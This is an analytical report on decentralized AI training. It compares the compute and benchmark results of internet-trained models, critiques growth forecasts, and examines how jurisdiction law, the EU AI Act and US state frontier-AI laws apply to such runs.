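| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
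| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 50 | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 25 | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, and most of the differences are small. By the 6ND rule, K2 used about 15% more training compute than Covenant-72B, and LLaMA-2-70B used about 77% more, so this is a respectable result for a model trained over the internet. Covenant-72B's final phase of pre-training included examples of instructions and answers, which may have helped it on tests like MMLU. Lidin and colleagues think that data and training recipes, not the network, explain most of the differences.

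However, these competing models are old. Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and K2 came out in 2024. In issue 449 of his AI research newsletter, *ImportAI*, Jack Clark describes Covenant-72B as a model that one would have been "pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024" but that is a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Results for the chat versions are more mixed. Covenant AI post-trained its model outside the network. The resulting chat version followed precise instructions much better than K2's (64.7% against 45.5%) and solved more competition mathematics problems (26.3% against 19.1%), but it did worse on grade-school word problems (63.9% against 79.0%) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%).

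More compute does not guarantee a better model. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing would produce. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first run of a continuing project, so a finished Consilience might have scored higher.

There is also some evidence that a given amount of compute produces about as much capability over the internet as in a data center. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, INTELLECT-1 scores about 98, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller conventional model trained with similar compute at around the same time. If that holds for larger runs, decentralized models are weak mostly because they are trained with so little compute.

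### How much computing power a network can gather

A run's useful computing per second is 6N times the number of tokens it processes per second. In Covenant-72B, 20 nodes each took 30 steps per round, and each step processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. Each round therefore covered 236 million tokens in about 21 minutes, or 186,000 tokens per second, which works out to about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The table uses the same method for Pluralis-8B and Hermes 4.3. The Marin figure is the average rate that run needs to finish in three months, and the last two figures come from Epoch AI.

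| System | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hermes 4.3 on Psyche | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Covenant-72B with 20 nodes | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Marin 535B | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would make it only 300 times slower than the Fairwater site. That speed looks about ten times too high. At that rate, the nodes would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days. Epoch AI may have used the chips' theoretical speed or counted machines that did not take part in the run. Based on figures Lidin and colleagues published later, the network was nearly 4,000 times slower than Fairwater.

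More machines were available than the developers used. Covenant AI accepted updates from at most 20 nodes per round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates each round and 16.9 had them accepted. Pluralis-8B was limited to 60 contributors' nodes and reached that limit within two days of opening to the public. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that tried to join over the whole run, of which 404 never got in.

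The early dashboard showed contributors supplying only 8% of the computing power, but that copy dates from about the time the first contributors arrived. The report shows that the total later rose to 39,749 trillion operations per second at full speed, about as much as 40 H100 chips. Pluralis ran all 24 nodes on the first and last stages of the model, and they averaged 504 trillion each. If its 20 nodes on the middle stages were similar, contributors supplied about 44% of the total.

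Even so, the contributors' combined computing power was small by industry standards. An average contributor's node supplied about 290 trillion operations per second. If all 612 applicants had brought two such nodes each, they would have matched about 360 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers hold the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. But Pluralis turned away most data-center chips to test its system on consumer hardware, so a run open to all hardware might have attracted more computing power.

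### What is lost as nodes multiply

Adding machines doesn't raise a run's useful compute in proportion. Epoch AI's estimate of the loss, a factor of 1.5 for eight nodes, comes from measurements of DiLoCo that Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google published in 2025. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then k copies of the model need

1.5^(log₈ k)

times the compute of a centralized run. For 20 copies the factor is 1.8. For 10,000, log₈ k is about 4.4 and the factor is 6.

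This may be too pessimistic for newer methods. SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training in the eight-node comparison by Sarfi and colleagues, so its penalty at that size was probably well below 1.5. But nobody has tested it with thousands of nodes, and Pluralis ran into a similar limit with far fewer. The last stage of Pluralis-8B, with 16 nodes, was the slowest and held up all the others. Avraham and colleagues decided against adding nodes there because more copies would have been more likely to drift apart, and they expected the slower learning to outweigh the gain in speed.

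They also compared the run with a centralized one on the same data. The decentralized model's loss was slightly higher, and more erratic early on. The centralized run lasted only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not of compressing their messages. In tests on a smaller model, training still worked when some nodes were ten times faster than others, and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the nodes completed an exchange.

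### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened in 2026

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute of decentralized projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, against 5 times for the frontier. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year. The time t needed to close a gap of 1,000 follows from

4^t = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.0 years

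Epoch AI itself estimates that the largest decentralized runs would take five and a half years to catch up with the frontier, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, they would not catch up until around the end of 2030 at the earliest.

Epoch AI doubted that the growth could last so long, and looked at two other networks to see how much computing power volunteers or paid strangers might provide.

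- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's machines perform about 943 × 10¹⁸ hashes, the network's basic calculation, per second. At $30 million for every 10¹⁸, the equipment is worth about $28 billion. Mining machines can't train language models, but the same money would buy a data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

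From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that rapid growth could continue for three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If the runs grow 20-fold a year, they would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Three to six years fits their fourfold annual growth relative to the frontier, a rate that applies only if the limits on decentralized runs rise fivefold every year. Better chips might raise those limits somewhat, but there is no obvious reason to expect volunteers or investors to keep pace with the largest AI companies.

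Growth in 2026 fell far short of the trend. Another twentyfold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December. The largest known run of the year was Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI published its forecast, and Pluralis-8B and Pluralis-13B were much smaller. If the frontier grew fivefold in 2026, the gap is now more than 6,000-fold. Even if both old growth rates resumed, closing the gap would take another 6.3 years, until early 2033. The sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes would add more than a year.

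One year is not much evidence, since such records come in jumps and the field has only a few developers. Pluralis's growth was close to the forecast for a time. Its page on past runs lists Node0-7.5B, which had processed 36.6 billion tokens by September 2025, using 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pluralis-8B used about 16 times as much compute nine months later. Pluralis-13B was a smaller run because the company meant it to test new software.

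The most ambitious plan came from Bittensor. After Covenant AI left in April, Jacob Steeves, known online as "Const", promised a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. A blockchain company's blog post, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), presents the plan as a bet that the network's incentives matter more than the people who built it. By August the project, called Teutonic, had produced a 10-billion-parameter model, a hundredth of the promised size.

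Each Teutonic contributor trains a copy of the current best model alone, whereas contributors to the other runs train a model jointly. A challenger that does measurably better replaces the current best model, whose owner receives all the subnet's newly issued tokens. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's description on Hugging Face, reports 2,163 such contests in 70 days, of which challengers won 203. The failed attempts added nothing to the final weights, so the contributors' total compute would greatly overstate what went into the model.

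### The optimists' case

Jake Brukhman argues in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that decentralized networks are a third competitor alongside the United States and China, and are closing the gap faster than either. He says roughly 80% of American AI startups build on China's open models, and he expects decentralized networks to solve an economic problem for those models. Presumably he means that their developers spend heavily on models and then give them away. Brukhman founded CoinFund, an investor in Pluralis, so he has a financial interest in the outcome.

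Pluralis's design is one answer to that economic problem. If no contributor ever holds the full weights, users have to go through the network to run the model, and the network can charge them. Avraham and colleagues hope that contributors could then earn back the cost of training.

The technical case for larger runs is fairly strong. In a model split by layers into stages, doubling the width (how many numbers represent each token) doubles the data that nodes exchange but quadruples each node's computation. Avraham and colleagues infer that a larger model needs less bandwidth per unit of compute. One exception is a model too large for the existing stages, because each additional stage adds another trip across the internet.

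Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion for the DiLoCo family. INTELLECT-1 sent all its values at 8 bits. Sending a quarter of them at 4 bits would cut traffic by a factor of 8, allowing a model 8 times larger over the same links. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so compute would grow by a factor of 8 × 8 = 64. Overlapping communication with training might double the possible model size again, multiplying compute by another 4. Together these changes would permit a run with 256 times the compute of INTELLECT-1, or 6 × 10²² × 256 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 30 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

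The main obstacle may therefore be the supply of chips rather than slow internet links. A Covenant-72B node did about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of useful work per second. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 17,000 such nodes, even with no loss of efficiency. Renting them at Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour each would cost about $2 billion. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100 equivalents and thinks a good part of it may often be idle, but the owners would still want payment. A company with $2 billion could avoid the efficiency losses by renting a data center instead.

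People sympathetic to decentralization have reached a similar judgment. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a report by Vance-Law and Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives. It finds working alternatives in most parts of the industry, but not in chip manufacturing or frontier-scale training. It also argues that the alternatives don't need to match the frontier to be useful.

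Brukhman's claim about growth was reasonable given the figures up to 2025, but the public record for 2026 does not support it. His description of the networks as training "frontier-scale models" is off by a factor of at least 1,000.

### Starting from a downloaded model

A group that wants a capable model can download one instead of pre-training it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times as much as Covenant-72B's. A group that downloads the model benefits from that compute, though whether a legal threshold would count that compute is a separate question.

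The two best-known decentralized post-training runs both started from another company's model. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Nous Research built Hermes 4.3 on ByteDance's model. Nous reports that Hermes 4.3 nearly matches, and sometimes beats, its earlier Hermes 4 70B, which has about twice as many parameters. The newer starting model probably accounts for part of that gain.

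Post-training usually needs far less compute than pre-training, and reinforcement learning suits scattered machines. The base models that decentralized groups start from also keep improving without any effort on their part. DoNews' *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese technology column, names DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-550B-Base among the leading base models of October 2026. A group that post-trains such a model for a few weeks could get much closer to the frontier than it could by pre-training its own for months.

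Model size would still be a problem. A 550-billion-parameter model is about 17 times larger than INTELLECT-2, so at the same speed each 14-minute broadcast of new weights would take four hours, unless the developers sent only the changes. Every node that generated answers would also need enough memory to run the whole model, more than a single gaming card has.

The approach also depends on companies continuing to publish strong weights. If they stopped, decentralized groups could keep using the models they already had, but these would fall further behind each year. Anyone with an ordinary cluster can also post-train the same weights, as Nous did for the conventional version of Hermes 4.3. A capable model from a decentralized group may therefore get most of its ability from the original company's pre-training and little from the network.

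## What "outside national jurisdiction" would mean

The claim that decentralized runs lie outside national jurisdiction is ambiguous, because lawyers use the word jurisdiction for three different powers of a state. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, separates them:

- Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules. A parliament uses it when it requires AI developers to publish safety reports.
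- Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power to decide cases. A court uses it when it hears a claim that a developer broke that rule.
- Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make people comply, for example by collecting a fine, seizing a server or arresting someone.

A training run can be beyond one of these powers and still be subject to the others. Suppose a law in country A covers a model's developer, and a court there orders the developer to stop training. If the developer's staff, machines and money are all in country B, country A can't enforce the order without B's help.

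### The Lotus case

The leading case on the limits of these powers arose from a shipping accident. On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus hit a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, which belong to no state. Eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

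France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the trial. Turkey replied that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the judges sided with Turkey, but they limited enforcement more strictly than the other two powers. They held that a state may not use its power "in any form in the territory of another State" without permission, but that it has wide discretion at home to apply its laws and courts to people and acts abroad. They added that Demons's alleged offense took effect on the Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory.

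The judges were evenly divided, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* objects to the idea that in international law "every door is open unless it is closed". Kamminga also finds the judgment too permissive on this point. He writes that, in practice, a state needs a sufficient connection to conduct abroad before it can regulate that conduct or try it in court. He considers the ban on enforcement in another state's territory uncontroversial.

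### Grounds for making rules

States usually base that connection on one of six grounds. The examples in the last column apply them to a decentralized run.

| Ground | Why the state claims authority | Example in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct takes place there | A country where a node operates |
| Nationality | The person or company belongs to that state | The home country of the coordinator or a contributor |
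| Effects | Foreign conduct has substantial effects there | A country where the finished model causes serious damage |
| Passive personality | The victim is one of its nationals | The home country of someone injured through use of the model |
| Protective principle | The conduct threatens essential interests, such as national security | A country whose security the model endangers |
| Universality | The crime is one that any state may try, such as genocide or torture | Probably none, for training alone |

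Kamminga warns that a law that fits one of these grounds is not automatically valid abroad, and that governments tend to pick whichever ground suits their policies. Passive personality, for instance, is most widely accepted for crimes covered by treaties.

The effects ground is especially important when a country hosts no part of a run. American and European authorities have used it in competition cases against foreign companies. In one US case, London reinsurers had jointly refused to sell certain cover to American insurers. English law allowed this, but the US Supreme Court applied American competition law because the refusal had substantial effects in the United States. Countries disagree about exactly what counts as an effect. Serious damage from a model would give a country a much stronger basis for jurisdiction than people there being able to download it.

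These grounds allow a state to legislate, but it may not have done so. English courts, for example, presume that Parliament does not intend a statute to apply abroad unless the wording is clear, according to *Digital assets and (electronic) trade documents in private international law* (2025), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales. A run may therefore be unregulated because no statute covers it, but still be within a state's jurisdiction, since the legislature could pass a statute that does.

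### The argument that online activity belongs to no state

The classic argument for independence from national law is in *Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996), which gives four reasons why laws normally follow geographical borders and argues that each fails online.

1. **Power.** A state can enforce its laws because it controls the people and things in its territory. Online, far too many messages cross borders for governments to control them.
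2. **Effects.** Conduct usually matters most to people nearby. A restaurant's name in Rio de Janeiro has little effect on a restaurant in Oslo, but a website affects Brazilians equally whether its server is in Brazil or Belgium.
3. **Legitimacy.** Laws get their authority from the consent of the people they bind, most of whom live inside the border. The users of an online service may live anywhere, and no local group among them has a stronger claim than another.
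4. **Notice.** A physical border warns travelers that the rules are about to change. People online often don't know which country they are dealing with.

Johnson and Post concluded that no country has a better claim than any other to subject online events "exclusively to its laws". They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, where users would develop their own law, and governments would generally defer to it.

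Much of this also applies to decentralized training. Nodes in a dozen countries may do similar work, a published model can cause harm anywhere, and contributors have no vote in most of the countries whose laws might affect them. The premise about power is harder to apply because training needs physical machines, and a government that may be unable to stop a message at the border can still seize a server with eight data-center chips.

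Under Johnson and Post's proposal, governments should defer to the users' rules only if those rules do not seriously damage the vital interests of people outside the network. If a collective published a model that helped criminals attack hospitals, the patients would be such people, and governments would not have to defer to the collective.

### Goldsmith's reply

Two years later, Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that a state can regulate without an exclusive claim. Lawyers had once tried to find a single governing law for every cross-border event, but by the late twentieth century they accepted that several states could regulate the same event. He argued that online transactions still involve people in one territory dealing with people in another, sometimes with harmful results.

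This answers the point about effects, because a state where people suffer harm has a legitimate interest in regulating the cause, even if other states do too. On legitimacy, Goldsmith pointed out that applying any country's law to a cross-border activity affects people elsewhere. In the reinsurance case, English law would have left American customers unprotected, just as American law restricted companies in London. The law required little notice in cross-border cases, and technology was giving people more control over where their information went.

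He replied that a state has the power to regulate foreign activity indirectly, through the users, internet providers and equipment on its own territory. Some people will evade such rules, but the rules can still work if they make the activity difficult or expensive enough.

Goldsmith agreed that users could settle many matters among themselves by contract. But these contracts can't replace criminal law and other mandatory rules that protect outsiders. Similarly, the contributors to a training run can agree on how to divide its income, but not on behalf of everyone the model might harm.

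In Goldsmith's view, spreading a training run over more countries increases the number of states with a claim to jurisdiction. Suppose an American company coordinates nodes in ten other countries, and someone uses the finished model to attack a bank in Japan. Each of the ten has a territorial claim over the nodes it hosts, the United States has a claim based on the company's nationality, and Japan has one based on the attack's effects there. That makes 12 states, not counting the home countries of individual staff and contributors.

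Johnson and Post thought such an outcome was absurd, because everyone online would have to obey every country's laws at once. Goldsmith replied that the number of laws that apply on paper matters less than the number a state can enforce. Tobago could pass a law for the whole world, he wrote, but it would have little effect on people with no connection to the island.

The Law Commission describes fully decentralized systems such as Bitcoin as existing "nowhere and everywhere, at the same time". The legal scholar Matthias Lehmann calls this omniterritoriality, meaning that the system has equally good connections to countries all over the world. This is mainly a problem in private disputes, such as those over contracts and property, where courts traditionally choose one country's law. For fully decentralized systems, the Commission proposed that English courts stop looking for a single law and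 weigh several factors, possibly including the terms of the protocol. Where an operator decides who may join, as Prime Intellect did in INTELLECT-1, courts can use the operator's location instead.

The objection about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a law journal article, argues that lawmaking across borders violates the right to self-determination when it imposes rules on peoples who have not freely accepted them. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, applies a similar idea to AI in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He writes that the few countries where companies build the leading models can regulate those models, although most users live elsewhere and did not choose the rules. But people harmed by a collective's model did not choose the collective's rules either. The objection is a good reason for states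 to limit their claims, but it doesn't show that they have no valid claim.

### Real gaps on the high seas

No state has territorial authority over the high seas. When the Lotus and the Boz-Kourt collided there, only France and Turkey, whose flags the ships flew, had any territorial claim. A stateless ship has no flag state to make such a claim. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a vessel it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, but states disagree about whether they may prosecute the crew without some further link. The crew members' home countries may still be able to claim jurisdiction over them as nationals.

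None of the decentralized runs described so far has been outside national jurisdiction. Their nodes were in homes, offices and data centers on land, so each machine was subject to the law of at least one state. A leaderless run would have no nationality, but its machines would still be on some state's territory and its maintainers would almost always be citizens of some country.

### Enforcing an order abroad

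The difficulty is enforcement. Goldsmith identifies three ways a state can enforce its law against someone. It can act against people or assets on its own territory, persuade a foreign court to enforce its judgment, or have the person extradited.

Attempts to enforce a judgment abroad or extradite someone often fail. States have no general duty to enforce each other's judgments, and courts may refuse when a foreign judgment conflicts with local policy. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so extradition for the training itself would be unlikely unless both had made it a crime.

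A state can influence what a company does far beyond its borders if the company has something to lose within them. In December 1995, Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with staff and servers in Germany, over discussion groups that broke German pornography laws. CompuServe blocked the groups, and because it could not yet block them in Germany alone, users worldwide lost access. Decentralized training companies with foreign customers or offices could face the same pressure, but a leaderless run has no business for a state to threaten.

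### Detecting and stopping a run

Before a state can enforce its laws on a training run, it has to know about the run and find someone able to stop it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) examine both problems in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community supplies the computing power without central coordination.

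Their definition of decentralized is narrower than the usual one because it requires a system to remove two kinds of central control. Control is technical when a single server combines the updates, and organizational when someone assigns work to the nodes and monitors them. A peer-to-peer run with neither would leave the authorities with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Even their own example, INTELLECT-1, doesn't fit the definition, since Prime Intellect directed that run, and they acknowledge that no training system had become fully decentralized by mid-2025.

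The runs organized so far were easy to detect because their developers announced them, recruited contributors and published results. Organizers who invite strangers to join a run have to tell them how. It is harder to find out who is behind each node, or to detect a private group that splits its training between several cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues think detecting such a group may be possible, but would be difficult unless the companies shared information. They also think progress on customer checks and monitoring is too slow.

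The number of chips needed for a frontier training run would help the authorities detect it. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute, and that cloud providers know their large customers. They were discussing companies that link their own or rented data centers, so the argument is weaker for thousands of privately owned machines. But the 17,000 nodes needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days would contain about 136,000 data-center chips, and renting that many would be hard to keep secret.

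*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that authorities could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if training across scattered sites keeps growing. Internet-based runs are still far behind the frontier, so they seem unlikely to reach that point soon.

Long calls the difficulty of stopping a fully decentralized model the "no-off problem". A company can switch off its servers, but a model spread across a network keeps working as long as enough participants stay online to run it. All of them would have to withdraw at about the same time, and those earning money from the model would have a reason to stay. Long considers this the main risk of his approach, although he argues that shared control and public training methods would reduce the overall danger from advanced AI.

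Pluralis has not yet created that situation. It ran every node on the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so it could have stopped the training by switching off its own machines.

Stopping training also doesn't affect weights people have already downloaded. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful model for many users still takes expensive hardware, usually in large data centers, which gives governments another place to intervene. A peer-to-peer network for running models could make intervening there harder too.

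### Whom a court order could reach

The table applies these points to the three example runs. It shows whom a court could order to act, not whether those people have broken any law.

| Run | People and firms within reach | Likely result of an order |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led | The company and its executives; its banks, cloud providers and hosting firms; known contributors | The company can halt the run and withhold the weights |
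| Foundation-and-token | The foundation, development team and known keyholders; storage firms; exchanges that trade the token; known contributors | Each can stop part of the activity, and a storage firm may be able to interrupt all of it |
| Leaderless | Any maintainers and contributors the authorities can identify; companies that rent out nodes; sites that host the code or weights | Local machines and copies go offline, while the rest of the run continues |

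A company-led run is the easiest to stop. An American court could order Prime Intellect or Nous Research to act, and Prime Intellect also had the internet address of every node in INTELLECT-2. A foreign court could act against any local assets or contributors, but otherwise it would probably need American help.

In a foundation-and-token run, the court has to find the person or company able to carry out its order. An order to a foundation would achieve little if separate keyholders controlled the software. For Covenant-72B, an American court could have ordered Cloudflare to close the storage accounts that the run depended on, wherever the contributors lived.

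Cryptocurrency cases show how courts can act before a defendant has been identified. The Law Commission counted at least 22 cases in which English courts allowed claimants to pursue claims over crypto-tokens against defendants abroad. The claimants were typically victims of fraud or hacking who did not know who had taken their tokens. They mainly wanted orders requiring exchanges and other intermediaries to disclose information or freeze assets. A court might likewise order an exchange to identify contributors to a training collective who had sold their reward tokens there. But this method depends on finding an intermediary with the information, and most of the English orders were provisional.

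A leaderless run might have no such intermediary. Suppose 20 equal nodes are training a model and a court shuts down the four in its country. The other 16 still have 80% of the computing power, so the remaining training takes about 25% longer. To stop the run, the authorities would need to identify someone who controls all of it, or persuade the countries that host the other nodes to act as well.

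## Who counts as the developer under AI law

A court can enforce an AI law against a training run only if the law gives a duty to someone connected with the run. Most AI laws assign their duties to one party for each model. The European Union calls that party the provider, and California, New York and Illinois call it the frontier developer. China regulates whoever offers a generative AI service to the public. A company that trains a model on other people's machines usually fits these definitions, but a group without a company often does not.

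### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It defines a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", free or for a fee (quoted in European Commission, 2025, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The words "other body" seem to leave room for a group that never registered as a company.

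Placing a model on the market means "the first making available" of it on the EU market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free. An upload to a public repository counts, and the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. If a team paid in tokens acts commercially, then Covenant AI placed Covenant-72B on the EU market when it published the weights on Hugging Face.

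The EU AI Act's rules for providers depend on access to the EU market. Under Article 2, they apply whether providers are "established or located within the Union or in a third country", and the location of the nodes doesn't matter either. A model trained entirely on American machines comes under the Act once its developer offers it in the EU. A run with all its nodes in Germany could avoid these rules if nobody supplied or used the model in the EU, though Germany would still have jurisdiction over the machines.

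Under the guidelines, if several people or organizations develop a model for a collaboration or consortium, which then places it on the market, the provider is "usually the coordinator", though in some cases it may be the group itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that who counts as the provider depends on the facts and the contracts. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

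The rule is easy to apply to a company-led run. Prime Intellect coordinated the INTELLECT-1 training run and published the model under its own name, so it would be the provider rather than the contributors who supplied hardware.

In a foundation-and-token run, who counts as the provider depends on who releases the model. An organization that commissions a model and puts it on the market is the provider, even if another developer does all the work. So a foundation that hires a team and publishes the weights under the foundation's name would be the provider. If the team publishes them under its own name, as Covenant AI did, the team is the provider. The people who run the blockchain that pays the contributors are presumably not providers.

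A leaderless run has no coordinator, so the group itself is the most likely provider. Its members could argue that their activity is not commercial. For the meaning of "placing on the market", the guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which occasional supply by hobbyists does not normally count as commercial. Volunteers who give away one model could reasonably make this argument, but it would be weaker for a group that rewards contributors with tradable tokens.

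### Open models and the EU representative

Providers have five basic duties, and developers of open-source models are exempt from three of them. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, which are mainly those trained with the most compute.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
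| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It must not charge for access. Covenant-72B appears to meet these conditions, so Covenant AI would have to produce only the copyright policy and the summary. It can do both without help from its contributors because it picked the data itself.

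The models Pluralis plans to offer only through a paid network would not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the company would not publish their full weights. Pluralis-8B is probably too small to count as a general-purpose model under the European Commission's guideline on training compute, but a successor large enough to exceed that guideline would carry the full set of duties.

The exemption from appointing a representative makes enforcement harder, because a representative gives the authorities someone to deal with inside the EU. Under the exemption, a foreign collective can lawfully offer Europeans an open model while having no staff, office or agent there.

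The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a group with no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million.

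### Frontier developers in three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply only to frontier models, which they define by a training compute threshold about 200 times higher than the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so for now their definitions matter mainly for future training runs.

The table compares the wording of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and *California SB 53* (2025), which is taken from AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

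| State | "Frontier developer" | "Person" |
|---|---|---|
| California | "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | No definition |
| New York | Same as California | Individuals, companies, partnerships, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert" |
| Illinois | "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" | Nearly the same as New York |

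The word "initiated" makes it hard for a coordinator to argue that its contributors trained the model. Prime Intellect could be the frontier developer of a large enough model even if all the computation ran on strangers' machines. The word probably also covers a person who starts a leaderless run by publishing the code and the first weights, then takes no further part.

A single contributor is unlikely to count as a frontier developer. California and New York include only someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and one node among thousands would supply a tiny fraction of that. The Illinois definition leaves out intention but still requires computing power above the threshold.

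In New York and Illinois, a group acting in concert can be the developer. Maintainers who plan a training run together, pick the data and agree on a release would probably qualify. Neither law defines acting in concert, so it is less clear whether the group would include contributors who install a program to earn tokens and never speak to anyone else in the run.

California's law does not define "person." The term must include companies, since the law refers to a developer's revenues and affiliates. The legislature told courts to interpret the law liberally, which might help a prosecutor argue that an informal group counts as a person, but the text does not settle the matter.

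Sending copies of the weights to nodes during training would not normally count as deploying the model. All three laws require certain documents when a developer deploys a model, but none of them treats sharing a model mainly for development as deployment. In a DiLoCo run, every node receives a full copy of the weights, but the coordinator would need these documents only once it offered the model for general use.

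New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". One node in Brooklyn, or one company there running the published weights, might meet that test. The law exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research, which could protect a university that lent its chips to a training run. Illinois uses similar territorial wording for its filing requirement. California's law has no clause on territory, so courts would have to decide how far it reaches.

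### The $500 million revenue test

The heaviest duties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic information when it releases a model, including its website, a way to contact it and the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but 24 hours in all three states if lives are in imminent danger.

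Large developers must also do the following:

- Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- Send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of their models.
- In New York and Illinois, file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and help pay for the regulator's work through a fee or a share of its costs.
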